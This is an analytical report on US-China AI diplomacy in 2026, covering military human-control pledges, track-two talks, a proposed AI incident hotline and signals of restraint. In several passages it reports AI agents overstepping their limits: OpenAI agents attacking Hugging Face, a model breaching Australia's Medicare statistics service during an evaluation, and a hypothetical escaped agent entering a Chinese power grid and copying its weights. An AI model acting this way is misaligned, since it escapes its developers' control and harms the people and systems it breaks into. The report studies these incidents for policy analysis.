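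The disagreement over the name is trivial in itself, but it helps show how far to rely on one government's account of what both agreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the White House's claim that the two sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Chinese state media kept writing "artificial intelligence". Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, put the Chinese for "super intelligence" in quotation marks in its November report on Bessent's plans. Either Beijing never agreed to the term, or it agreed only that Washington could use it.

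Both texts say the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that reciprocity means one side can't have all the rights while the other has all the obligations. Washington could agree with that definition, since each government accuses the other of wanting such an arrangement.

### Did the November dialogue happen?

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange about testing would have been the first sign that the dialogue covered technical matters.

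Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump lists farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as subjects for cooperation. The article does not mention a separate AI session or any exchange about testing. In AsiaOne's account, Bessent also described neither when he listed the trip's achievements on CNBC the next day.

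As of early December, six months after the leaders first agreed to a dialogue, there was no public record of a session separate from their own conversation. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may be counting the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce, which could leave little time for AI.

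### What the human-control pledges rule out

According to Bessent, the main result on AI from Shenzhen was the pledge on military decisions. He worded it three ways on CNBC. In the broadest version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The table compares the literal meaning of the broadest and narrowest versions with that of the Lima pledge.

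| Use of AI | Lima | "Any military decisions" | "No major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches a nuclear missile by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI warns of an attack and a president decides how to respond | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ship's guns shoot down a missile automatically | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An officer launches drones that choose their own targets | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
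| AI agents break into a foreign power grid without orders | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |

The leaders are unlikely to have agreed to the broadest version. Both navies have long had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person may be too slow. Most of these guns don't use modern AI, but a replacement that did would break the rule. The narrowest version is more plausible, but it would forbid very little, because a general's order to invade would count as human involvement even if machines then chose every target.

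Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. China has not publicly confirmed the pledge. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's usual phrase about keeping AI in general "under human control". By contrast, both governments published the nuclear pledge after the Lima meeting.

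Beijing may well have agreed to something like what Bessent described, because it fits what Chinese diplomats already say. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, China's delegate promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. But a pledge that only one government has announced is a poor confidence-building measure, because it can create a new misunderstanding. If China deployed an autonomous weapon, Washington might think Beijing had broken a promise that Beijing didn't think it had made.

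At the A Coruña summit, 35 countries signed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and called for clear chains of command and careful testing. The United States and China did not sign. Both had endorsed a vaguer text at the first of these summits, in 2023, and a year later the United States signed a more detailed one without China. This record suggests that both governments prefer pledges with few details. It doesn't prove that either wants machines to make military decisions, since the Trump administration has avoided many international statements on AI.

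Neither side gave up much at Lima. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. China's top leaders tightly control its nuclear weapons and say they would never use them first, so China has had less need for split-second decisions. A country that let a machine start a nuclear war would endanger itself, so T is below C in the terms of the earlier games, and each side would want to keep this promise even if the other didn't.

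A government might be tempted to take people out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons if it feared that a strike could kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union feared such a strike by the United States in the 1980s. It built a system called Perimeter, which could pass the authority to retaliate to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Even so, the Soviets are believed to have kept people in the chain. A government with similar fears and much better software might one day leave them out, which the Lima pledge would forbid.

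The pledge covers only the final decision. AI may still watch for missiles, choose targets and advise on a response, and any of these could mislead a president who had a few minutes to decide. Sun, a scholar at Tsinghua, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and says both countries should consider AI's possible benefits. He suggests breaking nuclear operations into steps and agreeing on which ones AI must not perform. That would make the pledge much more useful, but the governments would have to describe parts of their command systems that they now keep secret.

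A breach would be nearly impossible to see. The software would sit inside some of the best-guarded computers in either country, and outsiders might discover it only when it was used. That also limits how much trust the pledge can build. Suppose Washington starts out 60 percent sure that China is keeping its word, and that a breach would have a 5 percent chance of coming to light each year. Two years without any sign of one should raise Washington's confidence to

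0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95²) = 0.62.

If a breach had a 50 percent chance of coming to light each year, the same two years with no breach discovered would raise trust to 0.86, above the 0.67 required in the trust table's starting case. But even if both sides could check a pledge, they would learn little from it about AI development, where the temptation to cheat is much greater.

### Unofficial talks

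Unofficial talks among scholars, retired officials and company staff, known as track-two dialogues, continued while the governments were not meeting. The longest-running dialogue on AI, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's security institute, began in October 2019, four years before the Woodside summit. Xiao and colleagues counted 14 rounds by June 2026, about one every six months.

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust, because both governments could see that AI might cause an unintended escalation. Funding from private foundations has also helped, because it means the dialogue has never depended on a government budget.

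Its most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and last updated it in January 2026. The definitions matter because "human control", for example, could mean that a person approves every strike or only that someone can switch the system off. If negotiators don't notice the difference, each side may later think the other has broken its word.

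The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists five sessions since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers. Neither the US nor the Chinese government adopted the list. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two years later, they came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, but the list did not oblige anyone to respond.

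Other dialogues have produced more general statements. Participants in an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" and that high-level negotiations with experts could be useful (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). Few people in either government would object to that, but it gives them little to act on.

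Supporters say track-two talks prepare the way for official ones. According to Brookings, they let participants explore new issues before governments have settled their positions. Some of the timing is consistent with this. In May 2026 Sun proposed extending the nuclear principle to other powerful weapons, and six months later Bessent announced a wider pledge. In June AI Safety in China, a newsletter, quoted another Tsinghua scholar who wanted "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and the governments agreed on one in September.

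That sequence doesn't prove that the scholars influenced the governments. Hotlines have been a standard remedy since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and the year's AI accidents gave officials their own reasons to want one. Sun wanted unofficial talks to work out the definition and scope of a wider pledge, which is the work track-two talks are best placed to do, but Bessent announced the pledge without either. An official text that borrowed a definition from the glossary would be stronger evidence of influence, but none of the 2026 summit texts defines anything.

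American officials complain that China sends spies to these meetings. The allegation is plausible, and spying matters if participants discuss unreleased models or ways around safeguards. But a track-two dialogue is meant to inform governments, and an intelligence officer who accurately reports what Americans fear would serve that purpose. The risk is also easier to manage than it is in an inspection, because participants can decide in advance what not to say.

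The other common complaint, that Chinese delegates lack the authority to negotiate, makes more sense for official meetings. Nobody at an unofficial meeting has that authority, so participants can suggest ideas without committing their governments. A bigger problem at unofficial meetings would be a scholar who only repeats the official line. Western researchers worry about this, according to China Focus, because Chinese institutions are closer to the state. That closeness also gives Chinese participants a better chance of reaching policymakers. American participants are more independent, but they mostly work apart from the security specialists who advise Congress and the White House.

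### Joint research without official talks

China Focus makes the stronger claim that cooperation in research on AI governance "intensified" while official cooperation collapsed. The official collapse is clear. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a summit declaration in Paris, and in June it dropped "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute. In September a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

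Researchers, meanwhile, kept working together. The same week as the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched a network for AI safety research that could deal with foreign counterparts. In mid-2025, 88 people from 11 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. Concordia AI in Beijing and the Carnegie Endowment have published work together. In March 2026, the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate advanced models.

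These examples show that research cooperation survived and took some new forms, but not that it grew, because China Focus doesn't count joint papers or projects before and after Trump's return. The International Dialogues on AI Safety became less frequent, with three in the 15 months before he took office and two in the period after. The Singapore Consensus also owed a good deal to Singapore's government, which hosted the conference.

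The essay explains more convincingly why this work survived. The work needed no treaty or government money, and both countries wanted to know how AI systems fail. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on presidents and their envoys, and it shrank in Trump's first term. No large international body assesses AI risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate, so researchers had a gap to fill.

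In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the United States and China in their original languages. They found considerable overlap in concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how they reach their results. This overlap is only a starting point, because two governments can worry about the same failure and still refuse to discuss how their own models fail.

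Researchers also have trouble getting their work to officials. China Focus notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions to the American and Chinese bodies that write technical standards, and suggests that each country appoint someone to do it. Early in 2026 it doubted that an official framework for AI cooperation would appear during Trump's presidency. The Beijing summit made that forecast outdated within months, but the dialogue that followed went to economic officials rather than to the researchers who had kept talking. Tsinghua CISS has urged both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose. If the exchange on testing that Bessent promised takes place, it would be a natural place to involve those researchers.

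## Would an AI hotline be used when it matters?

The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026. That should be one of their easier promises to keep, since they give up much less by warning each other than they would by limiting AI development. But Washington and Beijing have had crisis lines since 1998, and China has often left American calls unanswered.

### What they have settled so far

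Officials have published almost nothing about how the channel will work.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | No agreed definition |
| Who answers? | Neither government has named an agency |
| How fast must a warning come? | Bessent expects prompt warnings, but there is no deadline |
| What must the other side do next? | Neither government has said |
| When does the channel open? | No date |

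American officials have described the incidents that would require an alert in two ways. Washington originally proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). By November Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving a government's own models (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious and involved American models, but it did not obviously threaten China's security, so whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing could depend on which description applied.

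Trade officials might be the ones to answer an AI hotline. China's commerce ministry said it would stay in touch with Washington on follow-up work through the trade-consultation mechanism that hosted September's AI talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If the hotline runs through the same mechanism, trade officials who receive a warning about a runaway AI agent would have to find someone able to understand it.

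After the Beijing summit in May, Karson and Koh of IAPS, an American AI policy institute, suggested a different arrangement in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Under their plan, the State Department would run the American end with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They would keep the armed forces out because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a quarrel.

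The proposal defines an incident as a sudden event in which an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Warnings would be voluntary and contain only technical facts. Governments would use other channels for attacks that clearly come from a state. That last rule may be hard to follow, since nobody may know in the first hours whether a state was behind an attack.

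By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working. In AsiaOne's account, Bessent did not mention it among the results of the Shenzhen trip.

### The record of the military lines

In January 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces would meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement set no rules for encounters and created no emergency line. A secure telephone link between the two presidents followed that April.

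On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. The two countries' maritime agreement was little help because it provided only for meetings.

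After years of negotiation, the two sides agreed in 2008 on a telephone link between their defence ministries, and they added video calls in 2015. According to Karson and Koh, a call on this link requires 48 hours' notice, which would be slow even for a collision between ships. The table draws on Freeman and McFarland's account of how the various lines fared.

| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
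| 1999: American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade | China's president refused Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: planes collide | 12 hours before the foreign ministry answered |
| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The defence link apparently went unused |
| 2020: China fears an American attack before the election | General Mark Milley used the defence link to reassure his counterpart |
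| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Neither Milley nor the defence secretary could reach his counterpart |
| 2023: an American jet shoots down a Chinese balloon | China refused the defence secretary's call |

Only the 2020 call went as the Americans hoped. Chinese leaders thought an attack might be coming and badly wanted to know whether it was. The Pentagon had also already learned of their worries through unofficial talks between the two countries. In most of the other cases, Beijing was angry or embarrassed, and it probably expected to learn little from a call.

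The balloon is the closest of these cases to an escaped AI agent. China said it was a civilian weather airship blown off course, while Washington said it was spying. American officials later came to think that the wind might have pushed a spy balloon off its planned route, so each side may have been partly right. China had not warned Washington that the balloon was coming, and after the United States shot it down, China said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. An American lab whose hacking agent strayed into China would face similar disbelief, because the agent could be a weapon even if its escape was an accident.

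In 2014 the United States and China went beyond consultation with two non-binding agreements, one on advance notice of major military activities and the other on how ships should behave when they meet. They extended the rules for ships to aircraft in 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported far fewer intercepts after Biden and Xi met that November. The rules had not changed, so the drop probably came from a decision in Beijing.

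China also cuts off routine contacts to show displeasure. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it cancelled several sets of military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement. Those meetings resumed 20 months later, in April 2024. By then relations had improved, so the two militaries had gone without the talks when they were most likely to need them.

### Safety equipment or a licence to speed

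American officials treat crisis lines as safety measures that rivals want even when relations are bad. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese leaders see them more as "seatbelts for speeders". They think American ships and planes should not operate so close to China, and that rules making these operations safer also make them look legitimate and encourage more of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States flies 100 missions a year near China and each has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous encounter. China can expect one such encounter a year. If better communication halves the risk and the United States responds by flying 200 missions, China can still expect one dangerous encounter a year, but it faces twice as much surveillance. This argument works only if the hotline makes the United States fly more missions, and there is little evidence that it does. The United States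 was flying such missions long before it had a hotline with China.

China has other reasons not to answer a hotline call. Its military writers describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and quickly reassuring the other side would give up those chances. Junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government risk accusations of disloyalty, so nobody wants to speak until the leadership has decided what to say, which may take days. Hu Bo of Peking University says that China, as the weaker military power, can't safely be as open as the United States.

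Some of this applies to AI, because Trump supports an incident channel but no limits on American labs. Beijing could reasonably object that the channel would make it safer for the United States to keep racing ahead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports, so Beijing has little reason to expect the channel to lead to limits. But an escaped AI agent differs from an American spy plane near China because nobody sent it there. China would hurt itself by refusing to hear about an agent already inside its networks.

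There are also signs that Beijing takes the danger seriously. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Karson and Koh note that Xi has recently spoken about technology getting out of control. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But China has often negotiated new crisis lines, including the 1998 presidential link, after a bad period in relations and then left them unanswered during the next one. An agreement to create a channel is therefore weak evidence that Beijing will use it.

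### Why Moscow answered

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how slowly the superpowers communicated. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a runner. Lawfare, an American law and security site, quotes the ambassador recalling that his staff could only pray the man would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl". *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that an American working paper from that December, on war through accident or miscalculation, warned how easily one side could misread the other. The hotline opened in August 1963.

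The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teletype rather than a telephone, which gave leaders time to read a message and think before they replied. Operators tested it every hour. Leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet forces would have seen the planes and, without the message, might have thought the United States was joining the war.

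Johnson's message revealed almost nothing that Moscow couldn't see, and both governments feared a nuclear war that neither could survive. According to Freeman and McFarland, Washington and Moscow went on to use the line dozens of times, though it is hard to say how much it helped. *Call me maybe*, a report on hotlines and global catastrophes, stresses that nobody has tested a hotline for limiting or ending a nuclear war. It also warns that existing hotlines might fail during a cyberattack. That would be a serious weakness in a channel for AI incidents, because an AI agent spreading through computer networks could disable the equipment that carries the warning.

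The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more ordinary danger. American and Soviet ships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer twice collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, stop aiming guns and missiles in mock attacks, and signal before doing anything dangerous. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to review them, usually with little publicity. The meetings continued through some periods when relations were very bad.

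The American and Soviet navies both benefited from their rules because each shadowed the other and had the same complaints. China has had less to gain from similar rules, since American planes patrol near its coast far more often than Chinese planes patrol near California. American and Soviet naval officers also met every year, even when there was no crisis. Karson and Koh want similar regular exchanges on AI, so that the people at each end of the hotline know each other before an emergency.

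AI incidents would also differ between the two countries. The most dangerous escapes by AI models are likely to start in the United States, whose labs lead, so Washington would often have something to report. Chinese developers can't see how people use their open-weight models, so Beijing might learn of misuse only after an attack.

### The incentive to stay silent

A government that admits an accident risks embarrassment and lost secrets, and the other side may not believe it. To compare this with staying silent, let K be the harm to the government from admitting the accident, and L the harm from the other side's response if it thinks the accident was an attack. Let d be the chance that the other side discovers the accident on its own and mistakes it for an attack, and b the chance that it believes a warning.

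Silence costs dL on average. A warning costs K + (1 − b)L, assuming that a government that isn't believed suffers the full response. Warning is the better choice if

b > 1 − d + K/L.

Suppose K is a tenth of L. If d is 90 percent, a government should warn if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of being believed. If d is 50 percent, that chance must be more than 60 percent. If d is only 5 percent, the government will stay silent even if it is certain to be believed. A selfish government will warn too rarely, because the formula leaves out the damage that a warning would help the other country avoid.

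The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Within five months governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Such a promise is fairly easy to keep because radiation sets off alarms abroad, but an AI agent that hides well might not set off any.

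A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australia's government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

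Australia is a close American ally and nobody feared that it would retaliate, yet the notice came about three months late. A hotline between governments could not have made OpenAI notice the breach or report it sooner. The delay may be partly because the harm was small, and a lab that found its agent in a Chinese power grid would have more reason to call someone quickly. But it would also have more reason to fear lawsuits and commercial embarrassment.

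Karson and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home. They would set up the channel anyway, because waiting for such systems could take too long. A California law passed in 2025 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Even 24 hours could be too long if an agent is copying itself from one network to another.

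### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose an American lab is testing an agent that finds software flaws. The agent escapes and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company, looking for more computing power. It hasn't damaged anything yet, but it could cut off a city's electricity. The table lists what each side would have to believe for the hotline to work.

| Step | American side | Chinese side |
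|---|---|---|
| The lab tells Washington | Admitting the escape is better than chasing the agent quietly | |
| Washington warns Beijing | China would probably find the agent anyway | |
| An official in Beijing takes the message | It will reach someone who can act | Taking it will not look disloyal |
| Beijing judges the warning | The details will be convincing | An attacker would not have sent them |
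| Both sides remove the agent | China will not keep a copy of it | Washington will not exploit what it learns about the network |

The lab may lose the first day trying to recover the agent without outside help. Washington may then hesitate to use the hotline, because its intelligence agencies would first want to know whether China has noticed. If they think it hasn't, staying silent will look attractive.

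A message sent over the hotline could wait in Beijing while officials work out who may answer it. Freeman and McFarland explain that a text-based channel would help because a junior official could confirm that a message had arrived without making a formal reply. Washington would at least know that someone had read it.

Beijing would next have to decide whether to believe the break-in was an accident, and the agent's activity might not settle the question. The American models that refused to help Hugging Face did so because their providers could not tell an attack from a response to one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Chinese investigators would have the harder task of judging what the people behind the agent had intended.

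Suppose Beijing starts out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. It believes that Washington would send a vague apology in 60 percent of accidents, and in 40 percent of attacks as a cover story. An apology then raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50 to 60 percent. Suppose instead that the warning includes the flaws the agent used and the addresses of the computers it controls, and that Washington would send such a warning in 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks. The estimate then rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92 percent. Such details are a costly signal, meaning that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating it. Sharing them can also hurt an honest government, because the flaws might include some that American spies were using.

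A working channel would also change how Beijing interpreted silence. If it expected a detailed warning after 60 percent of accidents and 5 percent of attacks, hearing nothing would lower its estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 to 30 percent. A lab that hadn't noticed its agent was missing could make its government look guilty. In such a case the channel might do harm unless both governments understood how slowly companies sometimes report.

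To remove the agent, the Chinese power company would have to describe its network, and Beijing would be very reluctant to share those details with the country most able to attack it. China might also gain from delay. If the agent had copied its model's weights onto a Chinese server, Beijing would have an advanced American model that it could not otherwise download. Washington would know this and might leave the server's address out of its warning, although the address is one of the first things Chinese engineers would need to stop the agent.

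## Can either side show restraint without a treaty?

A government could show restraint without signing or enforcing anything, by doing something that would be too great a sacrifice for a country planning to race. A detailed warning about an escaped agent is convincing for a similar reason, because an attacker would hate to send one. The two governments could also manage without a treaty by taking precautions that serve their own interests, or by threatening to wreck any attempt by the other to win outright.

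### What a cheat would not copy

A costly signal works only if a government that means to cheat would lose more by sending it than it would gain from its rival's trust, while an honest government would lose less than it would gain.

Suppose a government is either honest or a cheat. Either type gets 4 if both countries race and 10 if both hold back. If it races alone, an honest government gets 8 and a cheat gets 14. If the government wins its rival's trust, the rival holds back. An honest government then holds back too and gets 10 instead of 4, a gain of 6. A cheat races and gets 14 instead of 4, a gain of 10. The costs below are invented.

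| What the government does | Cost if honest | Cost if a cheat | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a speech | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Spends money | 5 | 5 | Both |
| Spends more money | 8 | 8 | Only the cheat |
| Gives up something that only a racer needs | 2 | 12 | Only the honest government |

A government that plans to cheat gains more from being trusted than an honest one does, so making a signal equally more burdensome for both doesn't help. If sending the signal meant a loss of 8, only the cheat would still send it. A good signal has to be more burdensome for the cheat than for the honest government.

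In Kydd's theory of reassurance, that difference comes from the risk that a rival will exploit a government that cooperates first. The first step has to be large enough that a dishonest government would rather take what it can immediately than pretend to be friendly, but small enough that an honest government could survive being exploited.

### Osgood's plan and Gorbachev's cuts

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, described a practical way to show restraint without a treaty in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. One country announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever its rival does, and invites the rival to respond with one of its own. If the rival does, the next concession can be bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the country retaliates just enough to undo the gain. It keeps the means to defend itself throughout.

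The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent a weak signal of restraint before he sent a strong one. In August 1985 he stopped nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. The United States kept testing, and Gorbachev ended the pause after about 18 months.

In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without waiting for the West. Six tank divisions would leave Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units. NATO had long feared a sudden tank attack on West Germany. The Soviet Union would badly need those forces if it was planning such an attack, but could save money by withdrawing them if it wasn't. Kydd counts such cuts among the signals that persuaded the West that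 Soviet aims had changed.

The savings make the signal harder to interpret, since even an aggressive government might have shrunk its army to rescue a failing economy. But such a government would probably have cut other forces before those best suited to an invasion.

The closest counterpart in AI might be a data centre with the slow internal connections described earlier, which hinder large training runs. Those connections would be a much greater loss to an owner planning a secret training run than to one who only wanted to serve customers. But the rival would need to check the cables and rule out a second data centre elsewhere, which is harder than counting tank divisions from the air, as Western governments could.

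American labs could instead follow Osgood and announce a one-month pause, which would use up about a seventh of their lead. Beijing could easily see that a release was late, but not whether training had stopped.

Rendall and colleagues suggest the gentler step of publishing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think even one-sided sharing makes sense, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They add that sharing would signal cooperative intentions, but this claim is weaker, because a government determined to win the race would also prefer its rival's AI not to escape. Sharing would reveal more about a government's aims if the methods also made the rival's AI more useful,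 since a government set on winning would not want to give such methods away.

### What a leading country could offer

Patell and Guest study a different kind of restraint: a promise not to use a decisive lead in AI to threaten rivals' survival. The United States could keep this promise without slowing down.

They reject signals that consist only of spending, for much the same reason as in the table. Both a peaceful United States and an aggressive one would want to stop a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gained its lead, and the aggressive one would benefit more from preventing the attack. They also see two problems that AI makes worse. A cost that looks large today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. A government that sincerely means no harm may also change its mind or lose an election before it has the power to cause harm.

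| Possible step | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Existing methods | Developers can remove the rule, and models don't always obey |
| Appoint officials with a record of caution | A willing president | People change their minds and leave office |
| Give Congress more oversight of secret AI weapons and first strikes | New rules or laws | It may suggest that such weapons are coming |
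| Keep valuable assets abroad as a deposit | A host that both sides trust | A dominant country might take them back by force |
| Build weapons that cannot strike first | New technology | An operator might trick them into firing |
| Make American systems shut down after an American first strike | New technology | An enemy might fake the trigger |

The first three steps are technically feasible now. Changing the rules for AI models is probably the easiest, because the companies write those rules and Congress would not have to act. But Beijing would suspect that the armed forces had a version without those rules. Oversight by Congress would be harder to reverse, if the wording were right. A 2014 bill on war powers, which never passed, covered combat that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces. An AI-enabled first strike might be over in a day and involve no troops,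 so a law with similar wording might not cover it.

One of the later steps, the deposit, would reduce what a government gains by cheating. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

Suppose a government used the same idea to back a promise of restraint. With T at 14 and C at 10, it would gain 4 by breaking its word, so a deposit worth more than 4 would remove the temptation. If T were 40, the deposit would have to exceed 30. An honest government could still lose its deposit to a false accusation. If the chance of that were 5 percent, it would lose an average of 1.5 from a deposit of 30, out of the 6 it gains from mutual restraint. At 20 percent, the expected loss would cancel the whole gain.

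Rivals' uncertainty about American power, which Patell and Guest stress, weakens the objection that no deposit or reputation is worth as much as dominating the world. Suppose Beijing rates the harm of a war at 20 and the harm of American domination at 100. If it were sure that Washington would gain a decisive lead, it would attack unless it put the chance of Washington abusing that lead below 20 percent. If it thought such a lead only 30 percent likely, it could tolerate up to a 67 percent chance of abuse. A few weak assurances might then be enough to prevent a war.

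Such reassurances would probably not be enough to stop a race. A country loses much less by racing than by going to war, so even if China felt reassured enough not to attack, it might still want to catch up. The American government has also been sending the opposite signal. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

### Safety in parallel

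In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) asks much less of both governments. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each would make its AI safer to protect its own security, whatever the other did. Their experts would then compare methods, such as ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would want even an adversary to have it.

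He argues that Washington should walk away from any offer to take up safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government with only that motive would do it half-heartedly. He also thinks the exchanges can work without trust. An official can say that his government takes a risk "very seriously", but in a long technical discussion it soon becomes clear whether anyone has thought hard about it. Such discussions help more with doubts about competence than with doubts about intentions, since a government can understand a risk and still decide to take it.

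MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and cite the 2024 nuclear pledge as a model. In their view, Biden and Xi negotiated when and how to announce the pledge, but neither leader made his commitment conditional on the other's. They would start with risks from hacking, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models that could damage infrastructure. Others want more from the talks. McGuire hopes for agreements that place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities" and some on China's, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until the exchanges have restored some trust.

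Even these exchanges need limits. Under a Carnegie Endowment proposal, each side could explain how it organises "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave before its release, but could not share the prompts used to extract sensitive data or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger.

Both countries already take some precautions for their own reasons. China makes companies register and test their models. In June 2026 Washington used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company temporarily withdrew them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, describes the wider result as a secret licensing system for the most advanced models. Such a system loses much of its diplomatic value when it is secret, because Beijing can't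 see the rules and so isn't reassured by them.

Some precautions are worth taking only if the other country takes them too. Suppose a precaution by either country would spare each of them $10 billion in damage. A country that considers only itself will spend up to $10 billion on it, even though the two together gain $20 billion. Parallel action without a treaty can therefore deliver precautions that cost a country less than the damage they spare it. These probably include testing models, protecting them from thieves, stopping terrorists from misusing them and publishing research on how to control AI. The Center for American Progress favors publishing such research even if China does not reciprocate, partly because Chinese developers might build it into their open-weight models.

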